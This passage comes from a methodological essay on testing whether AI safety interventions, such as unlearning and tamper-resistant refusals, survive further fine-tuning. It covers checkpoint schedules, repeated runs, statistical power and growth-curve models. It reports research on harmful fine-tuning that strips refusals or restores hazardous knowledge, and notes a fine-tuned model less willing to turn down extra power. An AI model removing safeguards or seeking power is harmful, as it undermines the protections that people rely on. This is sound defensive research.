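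The material may not be the only reason, since the network for faces was also about 14 times as large as the one for digits. Each score comes from one run and 128 generated images. The formula ignores the direction of change, so a fall in forgotten images would count as recovery. Even so, all four methods scored on the same side of 1 for each dataset, which would be unlikely if the scores were mostly noise.

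A score above 1 means that the unlearned model relearned more than a reference model that never learned the facts, but it doesn't distinguish retained information from faster learning. To separate the two, researchers would have to train both models on the same four fifths of the facts and test them on the remaining fifth, which must be independent of the rest. If only the unlearned model improves on the held-out facts, it must have retained them. If both improve equally, the facts were not independent or the models became better at guessing. If the unlearned model is ahead only on the four fifths used for retraining, the cause could be either retained information or faster learning.

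Reference models for hazardous knowledge are rare, but O'Brien and colleagues have released both their filtered and unfiltered models. A researcher can now unlearn hazardous biology from an unfiltered model, then give it and a filtered model the same further training. The comparison is imperfect because the filters also removed a good deal of harmless science. A filtered model might therefore relearn more slowly than one that lacked only the hazardous knowledge, which would make unlearning look worse than it is.

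## Planning the further training, the checkpoints and the repeats

Giving two models the same further training tests their durability only if that training can change a model. Further training varies in kind (what the model is trained to do) and amount (the number and size of the steps). An intervention that withstands one kind or amount may not withstand another, so a claim of durability should specify both.

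### Kinds of further training

Hossain and colleagues tested CRL, a defence that extends circuit breaking, against harmless and harmful fine-tuning. After harmless fine-tuning, the defended Llama model had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended one. Both scored 0.85 after the harmful kinds, so CRL gives some protection against a customer accidentally weakening the safeguards but almost none against someone trying to remove them.

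Harmless datasets also differ in how much they weaken safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Alpaca and Dolly for five epochs, saved a checkpoint after each epoch, and repeated every run with five random seeds (a seed fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the examples). They then trained one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, on its own answers to the same questions, for a total of 150 checkpoints. Harmful compliance rose far less with the model's own answers than with the human-written ones. This fits Huang and colleagues' theory that data barely change a model when they match what it already writes. An intervention could therefore pass a long test only because the training data contained little that was new to the model.

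Even translating the training data can change the result. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and fine-tuned six base models on each version. This made 357 models in total, including the originals and some extra checks. The table shows how often three of the models complied with harmful requests in English, averaged over three seeds.

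| Model | Before | After training in English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

A tester who used only the English data would have thought Llama's refusals were fairly durable. The test language also matters, since the Llama model trained in Hindi complied more often with English requests but less often with Hindi ones, where its rate fell from 23.0% to 13.7%. Qwen's fall is probably not a gain in safety, because the model also complied with fewer ordinary requests afterwards. Across the six models, changes in safety had no consistent relation to changes in general ability, so a stable exam score is not evidence that refusals have persisted.

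### Settings that show nothing

The amount of training can be too small or too large to be informative. Chen and colleagues varied the settings of their relearning test on the small model that had unlearned invented biographies. These are some of their results for different step sizes, with extraction strength first and utility in brackets:

| Step size | Reference model | RMU | NPO | Forget-retain pruning |
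|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.060 (0.593) | 0.035 (0.581) | 0.085 (0.568) | 0.062 (0.405) |
| Smallest | 0.062 (0.590) | 0.047 (0.584) | 0.104 (0.565) | 0.095 (0.467) |
| Medium | 0.103 (0.582) | 0.611 (0.592) | 0.259 (0.590) | 0.178 (0.499) |
| Largest | 0.109 (0.446) | 0.134 (0.445) | 0.134 (0.442) | 0.129 (0.337) |

The smallest steps restored hardly anything in any model. The largest also restored little, but every model lost a good part of its general ability, including the reference model, which had nothing to relearn. Only the medium steps showed a difference between the methods. RMU regained 0.576 with medium steps but only 0.012 and 0.099 at the two extremes, so a tester who tried only the extremes would have called it durable.

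Step size is one of several settings that can cause this. When Chen and colleagues changed only the rule that turns errors into weight updates, three of five versions of the test were uninformative, two because they restored nothing and one because it ruined every model. In a very long test, models may also have time to learn the material as if it were new. After ten epochs, RMU had reached 0.999, NPO 0.820 and pruning 0.752, but the reference model had also risen to 0.365, so ordinary learning could explain a good part of the rise in the other models.

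Chen and colleagues disregard any setting in which no method regained at least 0.10. That is sensible here, because RMU had regained much more than that under other settings. In a study where every method was new, the same criterion could throw out a perfectly good test because all the methods had withstood it. The difficulty has the same form as the confusion between a weak start and fast decay. Roughly,

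change in score = strength of the training × susceptibility of the model

and a change of zero fits either a weak dose or a durable intervention. If the same training moves a second model that is known to be susceptible, the dose was not too weak. The rule is therefore to show that the further training can move a movable model, without wrecking it, before calling another model durable.

The untreated model usually can't serve as this check, because it has no refusals to lose or already has the knowledge that relearning would restore. For unlearning, a model treated with RMU would work, since relearning has reversed RMU in multiple studies. For a defence meant to protect existing refusals, the undefended chat model is enough, and Zloczower and colleagues included one for each of the four models in their 72 runs. Plaut's study of agents would have benefited from such a check, because its helpfulness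 training didn't make even the untreated models more helpful.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions and varied only the share of subtly harmful answers, so every model received the same amount of training. A null result at a lower share counted only if the fully harmful version had produced a measurable change. The baseline was a model trained on correct answers to the same questions, which separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 79% after training on correct answers and 62% after training on harmful ones. The fall after training on correct answers was about a third of the total fall, but with only 35 requests it was within the noise.

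### Verdicts that later tests overturned

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two defences, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. TAR removes hazardous knowledge and then trains the model against simulated attempts to restore it. Their developers had reported that both defences strongly resisted further training.

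For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues used the released model, code and data, and changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them instead of using the original program's fixed order. They ran each test five times. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, but at two of the learning rates the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, the original study had reported that two of three training setups restored none of the unlearned knowledge and that the third restored part of it, reaching about 45% accuracy on the biology questions. In five repeats, the highest accuracy was above 60% for all three setups, close to that of the model before unlearning.

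Taking the worst of five runs is fair if the concern is someone who can try again. A company worried about its customers' ordinary fine-tuning would care more about the average. The worst result also tends to get worse with more runs, so both sides of a comparison need the same number of runs.

TAR's developers confirmed the finding in a later version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They traced it to a software library that had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one, so their repeats had not varied the order of the data as intended. In five new runs of 1,000 steps, the defence held consistently for about 500 steps, but then the runs diverged, so a single run could have given a misleading result for the second half.

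Qi and colleagues also found that the training software, the learning-rate schedule and the wording around the test questions could each change the outcome. In an early TAR model, accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% without further training when they put the questions in the model's usual chat format. TAR's developers had meanwhile found a fault in their training data. Their corrected model no longer had the chat-format weakness, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

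One of Qi and colleagues' observations shows a limit of the rule about movable models. Under some of the original setups, the TAR model's error jumped in the first few steps. They suspect that the large updates that followed damaged the model, which would explain why it learned so little. A setup that avoided the jump consistently restored the knowledge. The original training might well have moved an ordinary model, so a tester also has to confirm that the treated model could still learn.

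*TamperBench* responds to this kind of fragility with nine types of tampering and a search over settings. In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a weakened test with few steps and little harmful data. One of them, Booster, then cut Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score after the weak test from 0.56 to 0.07, but every defended model scored at least 0.82 after the full-strength test. Researchers who reported only the weak test could honestly have called Booster a success.

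A search for the most harmful result needs a limit on how much ability the model can lose. Without one, Hossain and colleagues' search found settings that lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a general exam from 59% to 18%, and a model that impaired may comply with every request but be of little use to anyone. With the limit, the search estimates the worst case well, but it doesn't show how the effect changes over the course of training. To measure persistence, researchers can use a small search to find an informative dose, then fix that dose and follow every model through it.

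### Arms, checkpoints and a horizon

The basic design has four arms: the treated and untreated models, each with and without further training. Scores can change even in the two arms without further training, where the weights stay fixed, because models sample their answers and because judges and servers vary. Kaplan tested every model twice, and the two results for one set of questions typically differed by about 3 points. Scores for a single unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Retesting the unchanged models alongside the others shows how much apparent drift comes from the measurement itself.

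The untreated model has to be identical to the treated one except for the intervention. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) compared three defended versions of Llama 3 8B with an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. The best defended model scored 0.321 on the paper's measure of tamper resistance, and the undefended model scored 0.316. A gap this small could easily come from the difference between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

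Dahlgren and Muhamed score each model every 100 steps of training, up to a fixed limit of 500, using the same 100 questions per test. They find that temporary recoveries sometimes interrupt the decline. With so few questions, some of those recoveries may be noise.

Even spacing is a poor choice when nobody knows how fast an effect will fade. In Cao and colleagues' runs, about four fifths of the median rise in harmful compliance had happened by step 50, before a schedule like this would have taken its first reading. Suppose a researcher can afford nine tests over 1,280 steps and the effect halves every 40 steps. Two possible schedules are:

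- Even: 0, 160, 320, 480, 640, 800, 960, 1,120 and 1,280 steps
- Doubling: 0, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 and 1,280 steps

On the even schedule, the effect is intact at the first test and down to 6% at the second, so the researcher learns only that it disappeared quickly. On the doubling schedule, the successive readings are 100%, 84%, 71%, 50%, 25% and 6%, which is enough to see the shape of the decline. But doubling leaves a long gap at the end. If an intervention holds for 700 steps and then fails, as TAR did in some runs after 500, the researcher can tell only that it failed between steps 640 and 1,280. One or two extra tests in the second half fix this with little extra work.

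Researchers must take the first score before further training begins. Otherwise it already includes some of the degradation, and the initial effect looks too small. They should also record the learning rate at each checkpoint, because step 1,000 of a 3,000-step run isn't equivalent to the end of a 1,000-step run, where the rate will usually have fallen much further.

Researchers should fix the horizon, the point at which training stops, before anyone sees a result. A researcher who stops when the curves look favourable can make nearly any intervention seem durable. The horizon should reflect how long the people of concern would train. If a company caps its customers' fine-tuning, the horizon should be that cap. For open weights, cost gives some guidance. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps probably cost around $200, according to the essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not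 hit*. At least for models as small as theirs, a test of a few hundred steps shows little about whether an intervention would withstand someone willing to spend that much.

Every checkpoint needs a capability score as well as a safety score, as the ruined models above show. It may also need more than one safety score. When Kaplan let Qwen3.5-9B reason before answering, a version trained on three-quarters harmful advice was only 1.2 points less likely than the baseline to turn down extra power or resources, a difference indistinguishable from zero. With reasoning switched off, the same weights were 30.4 points less likely to do so. A study that tested only with reasoning on would have reported that the model was highly resistant to harmful training. If users can change a setting like this, each checkpoint should be tested with it on and off.

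### Four levels of repetition

A study can repeat its measurements over prompts, sampled answers to each prompt, training runs and base models. Each level accounts for a different source of random variation, so many repeats at one level don't make up for few at another.

More prompts make a score more representative of the requests that people might send, provided the prompts are really different. Kaplan's 180 questions on a topic are 30 questions in six wordings each, and Kaplan counts them as 30 independent items. A standard formula gives the effective number:

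effective number = number of prompts / (1 + (wordings per question − 1) × correlation between wordings)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 180 prompts are worth about 51 independent ones.

Sampling several answers to each prompt makes scores depend less on chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) finds that a single answer gives the wrong label, safe or unsafe, for 7.6% of prompts. When Fraser and colleagues tested individual models five times each, the results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals, so later scores in a study may be noisier than the starting score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends sampling more answers or using the model's probabilities directly, and advises against making sampling less random just to get steadier scores.

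Neither kind of repetition shows what would happen if someone ran the training again. When Fraser and colleagues trained a Llama model on Dolly for four epochs, it complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests across five seeds. Each score came from 440 prompts, so its standard error is about 2 points. Chance in the answers alone would typically spread five such scores over about 5 points, so much of the 9-point range probably came from the training itself. But this was the largest of many ranges, so chance may explain more of it than this comparison suggests.

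*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports the same problem. Its researchers trained and tested one configuration of their defence twice and got resilience scores of 72.0 and 81.0. A rival method had scored 82.0, so the defence looked either clearly worse or about equal, depending on the run. The harm score before the attack also differed between runs, at 24 and 32, so chance had affected the initial effect as well as its persistence. The tests were so small that a gap of 20 percentage points in refusals was a difference of only two replies. The researchers therefore declined to rank the methods.

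Repeating only the further training misses the variation that comes from applying the intervention. If a researcher applies an intervention once and then fine-tunes the resulting model in five separate runs, all five share any chance effects of that one application. A claim about a method, rather than about one finished model, requires repeating the intervention too.

Base models are the last level to repeat, and often the most neglected. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 base models, from 25 pretraining datasets with three pretraining seeds each, gave each model the same safety training under two seeds, and measured how often it failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for 19%. The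 estimates are rough (the first could be anywhere from 12% to 70%), but they suggest that repeating only the safety training would miss most of the variation. The base model also mattered in Hawkins and colleagues' table, where identical data raised compliance in two of the models and lowered it in the third.

Few studies have the resources to test many base models. A study that uses a single base model can still reach a sound conclusion about that model, and testing two or three from different developers would at least show whether the result goes in the same direction for each.

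### How small a difference a study can detect

The standard error of a compliance rate p measured on n independent prompts is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 300 prompts and a rate near 50%, this is 2.9 points. A comparison of how much two models declined uses four scores:

difference between declines = (T(t) − T(0)) − (U(t) − U(0))

If the four errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard error doubles to 5.8 points. A difference of 10 points is then only 1.7 standard errors, which could plausibly be due to chance. By Kaplan's criterion, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors, which here is 16 points. Having the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference would take 784 prompts.

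Using the same prompts for all four scores helps a great deal. Some requests are easy to refuse and others hard, and this raises or lowers all four scores together. When the researcher calculates the difference separately for each prompt and then averages, that shared part cancels. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for two models, which works equally well for the four-score difference:

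paired standard error = √(variance of the per-prompt differences / number of prompts)

If answers to the same prompt are equally correlated between every two of the four tests, the standard error is 5.8 × √(1 − correlation) points. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 4.1 points and halves the number of prompts needed to detect a 10-point difference, to 392.

The correlation could be higher than that. In Chang and colleagues' study, the refusal patterns of two models that shared a base model but not a safety-training seed had a correlation of 0.984, after correction for sampling randomness. The correlation was 0.811 between different pretraining runs on the same data. Further training will probably disturb the pattern more than changing the seed did, and single answers add noise that the correction removed. If a model complies 90% of the time with half the prompts and 10% of the time with the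 rest, in all four tests, then one answer per prompt gives a correlation of 0.64 and a standard error of 3.5 points. With five answers per prompt, the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

All these figures treat each training run as if it would come out the same way again. Suppose instead that the score after further training varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, roughly what Fraser and colleagues' most extreme range implies. If the correlation between tests is 0.5 and each prompt gets one answer per run, the totals are approximately:

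| Prompts | Training runs per arm | Answers per checkpoint in each arm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 7.0 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 5.8 points |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 4.5 points |
| 600 | 5 | 3,000 | 3.8 points |

With one run per arm, no number of prompts can bring the standard error below 5.7 points, so a 10-point difference will always be less than two standard errors. A researcher with one run can't see this, because the usual formula would give a standard error of only 1.3 points for the 3,000 prompts. Five runs with a fifth as many prompts each need the same number of answers and give a much better estimate, though they require five times as much training.

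The variation between runs is hard to estimate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training a model to reason in Greek, measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Assuming the true value was 4.4, the researchers calculated that they would need about 11 runs per arm to confirm their largest effect, of 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. The variation also depended on what they measured, since accuracy changed from run to run but the model reasoned entirely in Greek every time. A few pilot runs that measure the actual safety score are therefore a better guide to the number of repeats than a figure from another study.

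## Fitting growth curves to the scores

A study with repeated tests produces thousands of answers, each from a known prompt, training run and checkpoint. A growth curve describes all of them with one equation that has separate terms for starting level and change. Researchers in education and medicine fit such curves to the scores of people they have tested several times. *Statistical points and pitfalls*, a short guide for medical educators, gives the example of men and women whose performance differed early in medical school and diverged further over 16 months. A single test at the end would have combined the early gap with the later widening.

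### The equation

For a test that labels each answer harmful or not, the model is

log-odds of a harmful answer = a + b1 × treated + b2 × g(t) + b3 × treated × g(t) + prompt term + run term

Here "treated" is 1 for models with the intervention and 0 for those without it, and g(t) measures the amount of further training the model has had, with g(0) = 0. The equation uses log-odds because equal pushes on a model tend to produce equal changes on that scale. The last two terms allow for differences between prompts and between runs.

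In the customer-service example from the first section, further training raised harmful compliance from 80% to 84% in the untreated model and from 20% to 69% in the treated one. If g(t) is 1 at the end of that training, the values are:

| Term | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.39 | Untreated model before further training (80%) |
| b1 | −2.77 | Initial effect |
| b2 | 0.27 | Drift in the untreated model |
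| b3 | 1.91 | Change in the effect |

Adding all four gives 0.80, which is 69% compliance. The effect at any point is b1 + b3 × g(t), so at the end it is −0.86, and

retained share = 1 + (b3 / b1) × g(t)

which comes to 31% here, against 25% in percentage points. An effect that lasts completely has a b3 of zero. Without an untreated model, the researcher can estimate only the sum of b2 and b3, which is 2.19, and can't tell drift from fading.

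The equation also works for defences with little initial effect, such as those that Zloczower and colleagues tested. If such a defence works, b1 is about zero and b3 is negative, because the defended model's compliance starts at about the same level as the undefended model's but rises more slowly.

The simplest choice for g(t) is the number of steps. The logarithm of (1 + steps) suits an effect that changes quickly at first and slowly later. A third choice is the sum of the learning rates up to step t, which accounts for a schedule that shrinks the updates as training proceeds.

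None of these will suit every measurement. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other half in their writing but could still interpret those rules in context. Their internal representations of the unused rules broke down only after orders of magnitude more training. The time until the models' writing changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the representations broke down was inversely proportional to its square. Summing the learning rate over training steps would therefore put runs with different settings on a common timeline for the models' behaviour, but not for the slower internal change.

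### Prompts and runs that differ

The prompt and run terms are random effects, which are individual departures from the average that the software models as normally distributed. A random intercept gives each prompt or run its own level, and a random slope gives it its own rate of change. *Domain-general cognitive functions fully explained growth in nonsymbolic magnitude representation*, a study of schoolchildren's sense of number, builds its model in steps. It starts with an average and no change, then adds a common rate of change, and uses a statistical test to choose the version that fits best.

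Every run answers the same prompts, so prompts and runs are crossed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) has a similar design, with 29,140 scores and every participant paired with every question and model. Its equation gives each participant and each question a random intercept, so a hard question doesn't count as new evidence each time it appears.

For safety studies, the random slope for runs usually matters more than the random intercept. Runs that fine-tune the same treated model differ at step 0 only by chance in the sampled answers, but they can drift apart later, as Fraser and colleagues found with runs that differed only in their random seed. Suppose the average slope is 0.5 log-odds per 100 steps and slopes vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. About two thirds of runs will then have slopes between 0.3 and 0.7. A model without random slopes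 would treat thousands of answers from five runs as independent evidence about the average slope, so its confidence interval for that slope would be far too narrow.

Prompts can need their own slopes too. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tests how models respond to children over several turns of conversation, calculates a separate slope for each model and topic. Responses about self-harm, sexual content, health and family often deteriorated faster, while responses to harmless prompts were mostly stable. These slopes measure change over a conversation rather than over fine-tuning, but an average slope for fine-tuning could hide similar differences between topics.

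With random effects, b1 also becomes the effect on a given prompt in a given run, which is larger in magnitude than the effect on the log-odds of the overall rate. If prompts vary with a standard deviation of 2 log-odds, a b1 of −2.77 corresponds to a difference of only about −1.8 in the log-odds of the overall rates. To report overall rates, a researcher should use the fitted model to predict a probability for each prompt and then average the probabilities.

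### Where time starts

The meaning of b1 also depends on where the researcher puts the zero of time. As *The Hitchhiker’s guide to longitudinal models* explains, the intercept is the predicted score when every other variable is zero, and time is one of those variables. Most researchers put the zero at the first measurement, but nothing in the mathematics requires it. These are the values for the customer-service example with three different zeros:

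| Zero of time | a | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.39 | −2.77 | 0.27 | 1.91 |
| Halfway | 1.52 | −1.82 | 0.27 | 1.91 |
| End of further training | 1.66 | −0.86 | 0.27 | 1.91 |

All three rows describe the same lines and predict the same scores, but b1 is the initial effect only in the first row, and in the last it is the effect that remains. Researchers often subtract the average time from every time before fitting, which puts zero in the middle. A reader who took the resulting b1 of −1.82 for the initial effect would underestimate the initial effect by a third. The correlation between runs' random intercepts and slopes also depends on where zero is placed, so anyone claiming that stronger effects fade faster has to specify when the strength was measured.

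*Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* quotes the sensible advice to code time to suit the main question. A study with two questions can answer both from one fit. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) tests whether exercise prompts based on AI-generated images or voices of the user stop working over time. It centres time on the average day and uses one fitted model to compare the groups at an early point and a late one. A safety researcher can likewise report b1 at step 0 and b1 + b3 × g(t) at the last checkpoint, each with its own margin of error.

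### An illustrative reanalysis

Chen and colleagues ran a relearning test on invented biographies for up to ten epochs, and their scores allow a rough version of this analysis. The table gives extraction strength (lower is better). The last column, which is not in their paper, is the difference in log-odds between NPO and forget-retain pruning.

| Epochs | Reference model | RMU | NPO | Pruning | Pruning's lead over NPO |
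|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 | 0.41 |

Pruning scores better than NPO throughout. In the original units, its lead grows from 0.023 to 0.086 by the fifth epoch, which makes it look much more durable. In log-odds, the lead only grows from 0.34 to 0.37 over the same period. Least-squares lines through the log-odds have an intercept of −2.25 and a slope of 0.38 per epoch for NPO, and −2.50 and 0.36 for pruning. With NPO as the comparison instead of an untreated model, b1 is about −0.25 and b3 is about −0.02 per epoch.

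Much of pruning's lead therefore comes from its lower starting score. On the fitted lines, the starting difference makes up 60% of the lead after ten epochs, and pruning's slower rise makes up the rest. If we use only the first and last scores, the starting difference makes up 84%. NPO's score rose less than pruning's in the first epoch (0.052 against 0.058), but it was still worse at the end of that epoch. Leaving out the last row changes the slopes only slightly, to 0.39 and 0.37.

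RMU has the strongest initial effect, but the effect also wears off by far the fastest. Its score rises by 3.16 log-odds in the first epoch, about six times as much as NPO's.

The reference model's line has a slope of 0.22, more than half the slope for either NPO or pruning, so ordinary learning may account for much of both. The table omits the untreated model, which b1 and b2 strictly require, and the reference model can't replace it because it had not previously learned the biographies.

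This reanalysis illustrates curve fitting but has too little data to rank the methods. It uses one table with no repeated runs, so we can't tell whether the 0.02 difference between the slopes is real. Chen and colleagues describe the rows as different lengths of training, so each row may come from the end of a separate run rather than a checkpoint within a single run. Extraction strength lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't the probability of an event, so its log-odds have no natural meaning. The models also differ in utility, which may affect how they relearn.

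### Curves that bend

A straight line assumes that each epoch adds the same amount. It describes NPO and pruning tolerably well but misses the sharp change at the beginning for RMU, where it puts the starting score at 0.14 when the real one was 0.035. A piecewise curve allows the slope to change at a chosen point, called a knot. With a knot after the first epoch, Chen and colleagues' scores give these changes in log-odds:

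| Model | First epoch | Average per epoch afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Pruning | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 3.16 | 0.78 |

Every unlearned model changes fastest at first, while the reference model speeds up later. We would expect this if the unlearned models recover something quickly and then learn the rest much as a new model would, though other explanations are possible. Researchers should choose the knot before seeing the results, or for a reason independent of them, because a knot placed where the curve bends will always seem to fit well.

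Another option is an effect that decays towards a level that never fades:

E(t) = E∞ + (E0 − E∞) × exp(−k × t)

E0 is the initial effect, E∞ the part that lasts, and k the rate at which the rest fades. Suppose an effect starts at 60 points, 15 of them permanent, and k is 0.01 per step. The effect is then 32 points after 100 steps, 21 after 200 and just over 15 after 500. The half-life of the fading part is 0.69 / k, or about 69 steps in this example.

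A curve of this shape fits the refusal data from Cao and colleagues reasonably well. With a limit of 22 points and k = 0.027, the curve comes within two points of all four of their median rises in harmful compliance for runs with weakened refusals. A straight line from zero to the last median, 22 points at step 200, would predict a rise of less than 3 points at step 25, but the actual rise was 9. The shrinking learning rate may have caused some of the levelling off, however.

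A fitted E∞ is a risky forecast even with clean data. In the earlier example, half of an 80-point effect halved every 50 steps and the other half every 500, leaving about 23 points after 400 steps. A curve that levels off at 23 points fits all five values to within about 1.5 points. But by step 1,000 the true effect is 10 points and still falling, which is less than half of what the curve predicts.

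More flexible curves also need more checkpoints. *Latent Growth Curve Models for Biomarkers of the Stress Response* recommends at least three time points to test a straight line and four or more for complex curves, though they need not be evenly spaced. The levelling-off curve has three unknowns, so it will fit three checkpoints exactly, with no data left to check the fit.

### What late checkpoints can't recover

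A researcher who knows the shape of the curve could estimate the initial effect from late checkpoints alone, but small measurement errors would become very large errors in the estimate. Suppose an effect decays exponentially to zero, and the researcher measures 20 points at step 400 and 16 at step 500. The effect falls by a fifth every 100 steps, which implies an initial effect of 49 points. If both measurements could be wrong by 2 points, the true values might be 18 and 18, which implies an initial effect of 18 points and no decay. They might also be 22 and 14, which implies an initial effect of 134 points, more than the scale allows.

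Several late scores therefore leave much the same ambiguity as one, because a high estimate of k can offset a high estimate of E0. For a straight line with equally precise scores, the correlation between the errors in the intercept and the slope is

correlation = −(average time) / √(average squared time)

When we fit a straight line by least squares to scores with equal, independent noise, the errors in the estimated starting level and slope can be correlated. With checkpoints at steps 0, 500 and 1,000, the correlation is −0.77. With checkpoints at steps 600, 800 and 1,000, it is −0.98, and the standard error of the starting level is 3.2 times as large.

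The problem is worse when part of the effect is permanent. An effect that falls from 60 points to 10 with k = 0.02 and one that falls from 30 to 10 with k = 0.01 differ by less than 0.2 points from step 500 onwards. A researcher with only late checkpoints could estimate the 10 points that last but would learn almost nothing about E0 or k, however many prompts they used.

In Chen and colleagues' data, a straight line fitted without the starting scores puts RMU's starting extraction strength at 0.27, nearly eight times the true value. For NPO, which changed more steadily, the line gives 0.10, and the true score is 0.085.

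### Time to a threshold

Researchers can also model training to threshold, the amount of training it takes for a score to reach a set limit. With a limit of 0.5 in Chen and colleagues' table, RMU crosses between the first and second epochs, NPO and pruning both cross between the fifth and tenth, and the reference model hasn't crossed by the end. The scores alone don't show whether NPO or pruning crosses first, but their fitted lines reach 0.5 at 5.9 and 6.9 epochs, respectively.

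Survival analysis can include right-censored runs without guessing when they would have crossed. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies together the shares of runs that get through each crossing time. Suppose that of five runs, one crosses at step 200, one stops at step 250 without crossing because a machine fails, two cross at 300 and 400, and one is still below the limit at 1,000. Four of five runs get through step 200. Three are still under observation at step 300, and two get through. At step 400, one of the remaining two gets through. The estimated share that lasts beyond step 400 is

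4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 27%

The failed run counts towards the total for as long as researchers observed it and then drops out.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method for agents in episodes of 20 steps, where the event is the first step at which an agent makes a claim and so ends its episode. Agents that never do so are unfinished at step 20. The study also fits an equation for the chance that an agent fails at a given step after getting that far:

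log-odds of failing at step t = value for step t + effects of the conditions

This version suits fine-tuning studies because a tester usually knows only that a run crossed the limit between two checkpoints. Each interval can have its own risk, and treatment can be one of the conditions. The same study reports the average time survived within the 20 steps, which is easier to explain than an odds ratio and doesn't require a guess about what happens after them.

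*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) studies how long models stay consistent under adversarial conversation. It includes accelerated failure time models, in which each condition multiplies the time to failure. Using this approach, a developer could find that a model with a certain defence takes 1.8 times as much training to reach the limit, which is probably the most useful form for the result. A company that caps its customers' fine-tuning needs a cautious estimate more than an average. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) estimates a lower bound for a related problem, the number of responses a model gives to a prompt before an unsafe one appears.

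Unlearning researchers have also begun to treat training time as an outcome. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measures how accessible forgotten knowledge still is before any relearning. Models in which it was more accessible needed fewer steps to recover it (rank correlation −0.70). The measure didn't predict which facts would return, but as a property of the whole model, it could be used in a survival or growth equation to predict how fast knowledge returns.

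These methods still combine the initial effect with its persistence, as any measure of time to a threshold does. Conditioning on the starting score helps, but it brings back the problem of choosing a scale.

### Has anyone done this?

No published study appears to have fitted a growth curve to a language model's safety scores over fine-tuning checkpoints, though several have the data to do so. Cao and colleagues, for example, grouped their 40 runs by whether refusals had weakened by the end and reported medians for each group. A growth curve could use all 40 runs without grouping them, and could estimate how much the rate of loss varies between models and between datasets. Even some self-described longitudinal studies don't follow the same model over time. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares older and newer releases from the same developers, which are different models, and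 finds fewer refusals in the newer GPT and Claude models.

The nearest precedent is *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), which tracks change within conversations. Four language models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and judges rated the visible symptoms from 0 to 54 after every four turns. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the models slipped out of character. The researchers compared five ways of correcting this, using a statistical model with a random intercept and slope for each conversation.

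A piecewise curve fitted the conversations without reminders much better than a straight line. Ratings fell by 2.39 points per checkpoint after the second checkpoint. This accounts for about 12 of the 20 points lost, so ratings must have fallen by roughly 8 points in the first interval. The most successful correction, in which another model wrote instructions about the behaviours that had drifted, slowed the later decline by 87%, to 0.32 points per checkpoint.

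Leins and colleagues also compared the starting levels separately. No correction could have acted before the first checkpoint, so b1 should have been zero. They found no difference between the conditions in an overall test, although in a second analysis one condition started slightly below the control. They didn't treat the overall test as proof that the groups started equal, and they checked that the slopes still differed when they measured each conversation from its own starting score. Even with 1,200 conversations, some of their fits produced warnings that the data could barely support the random effects. Such warnings will probably be more common in a fine-tuning study with five runs per arm.

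### When decay curves fail

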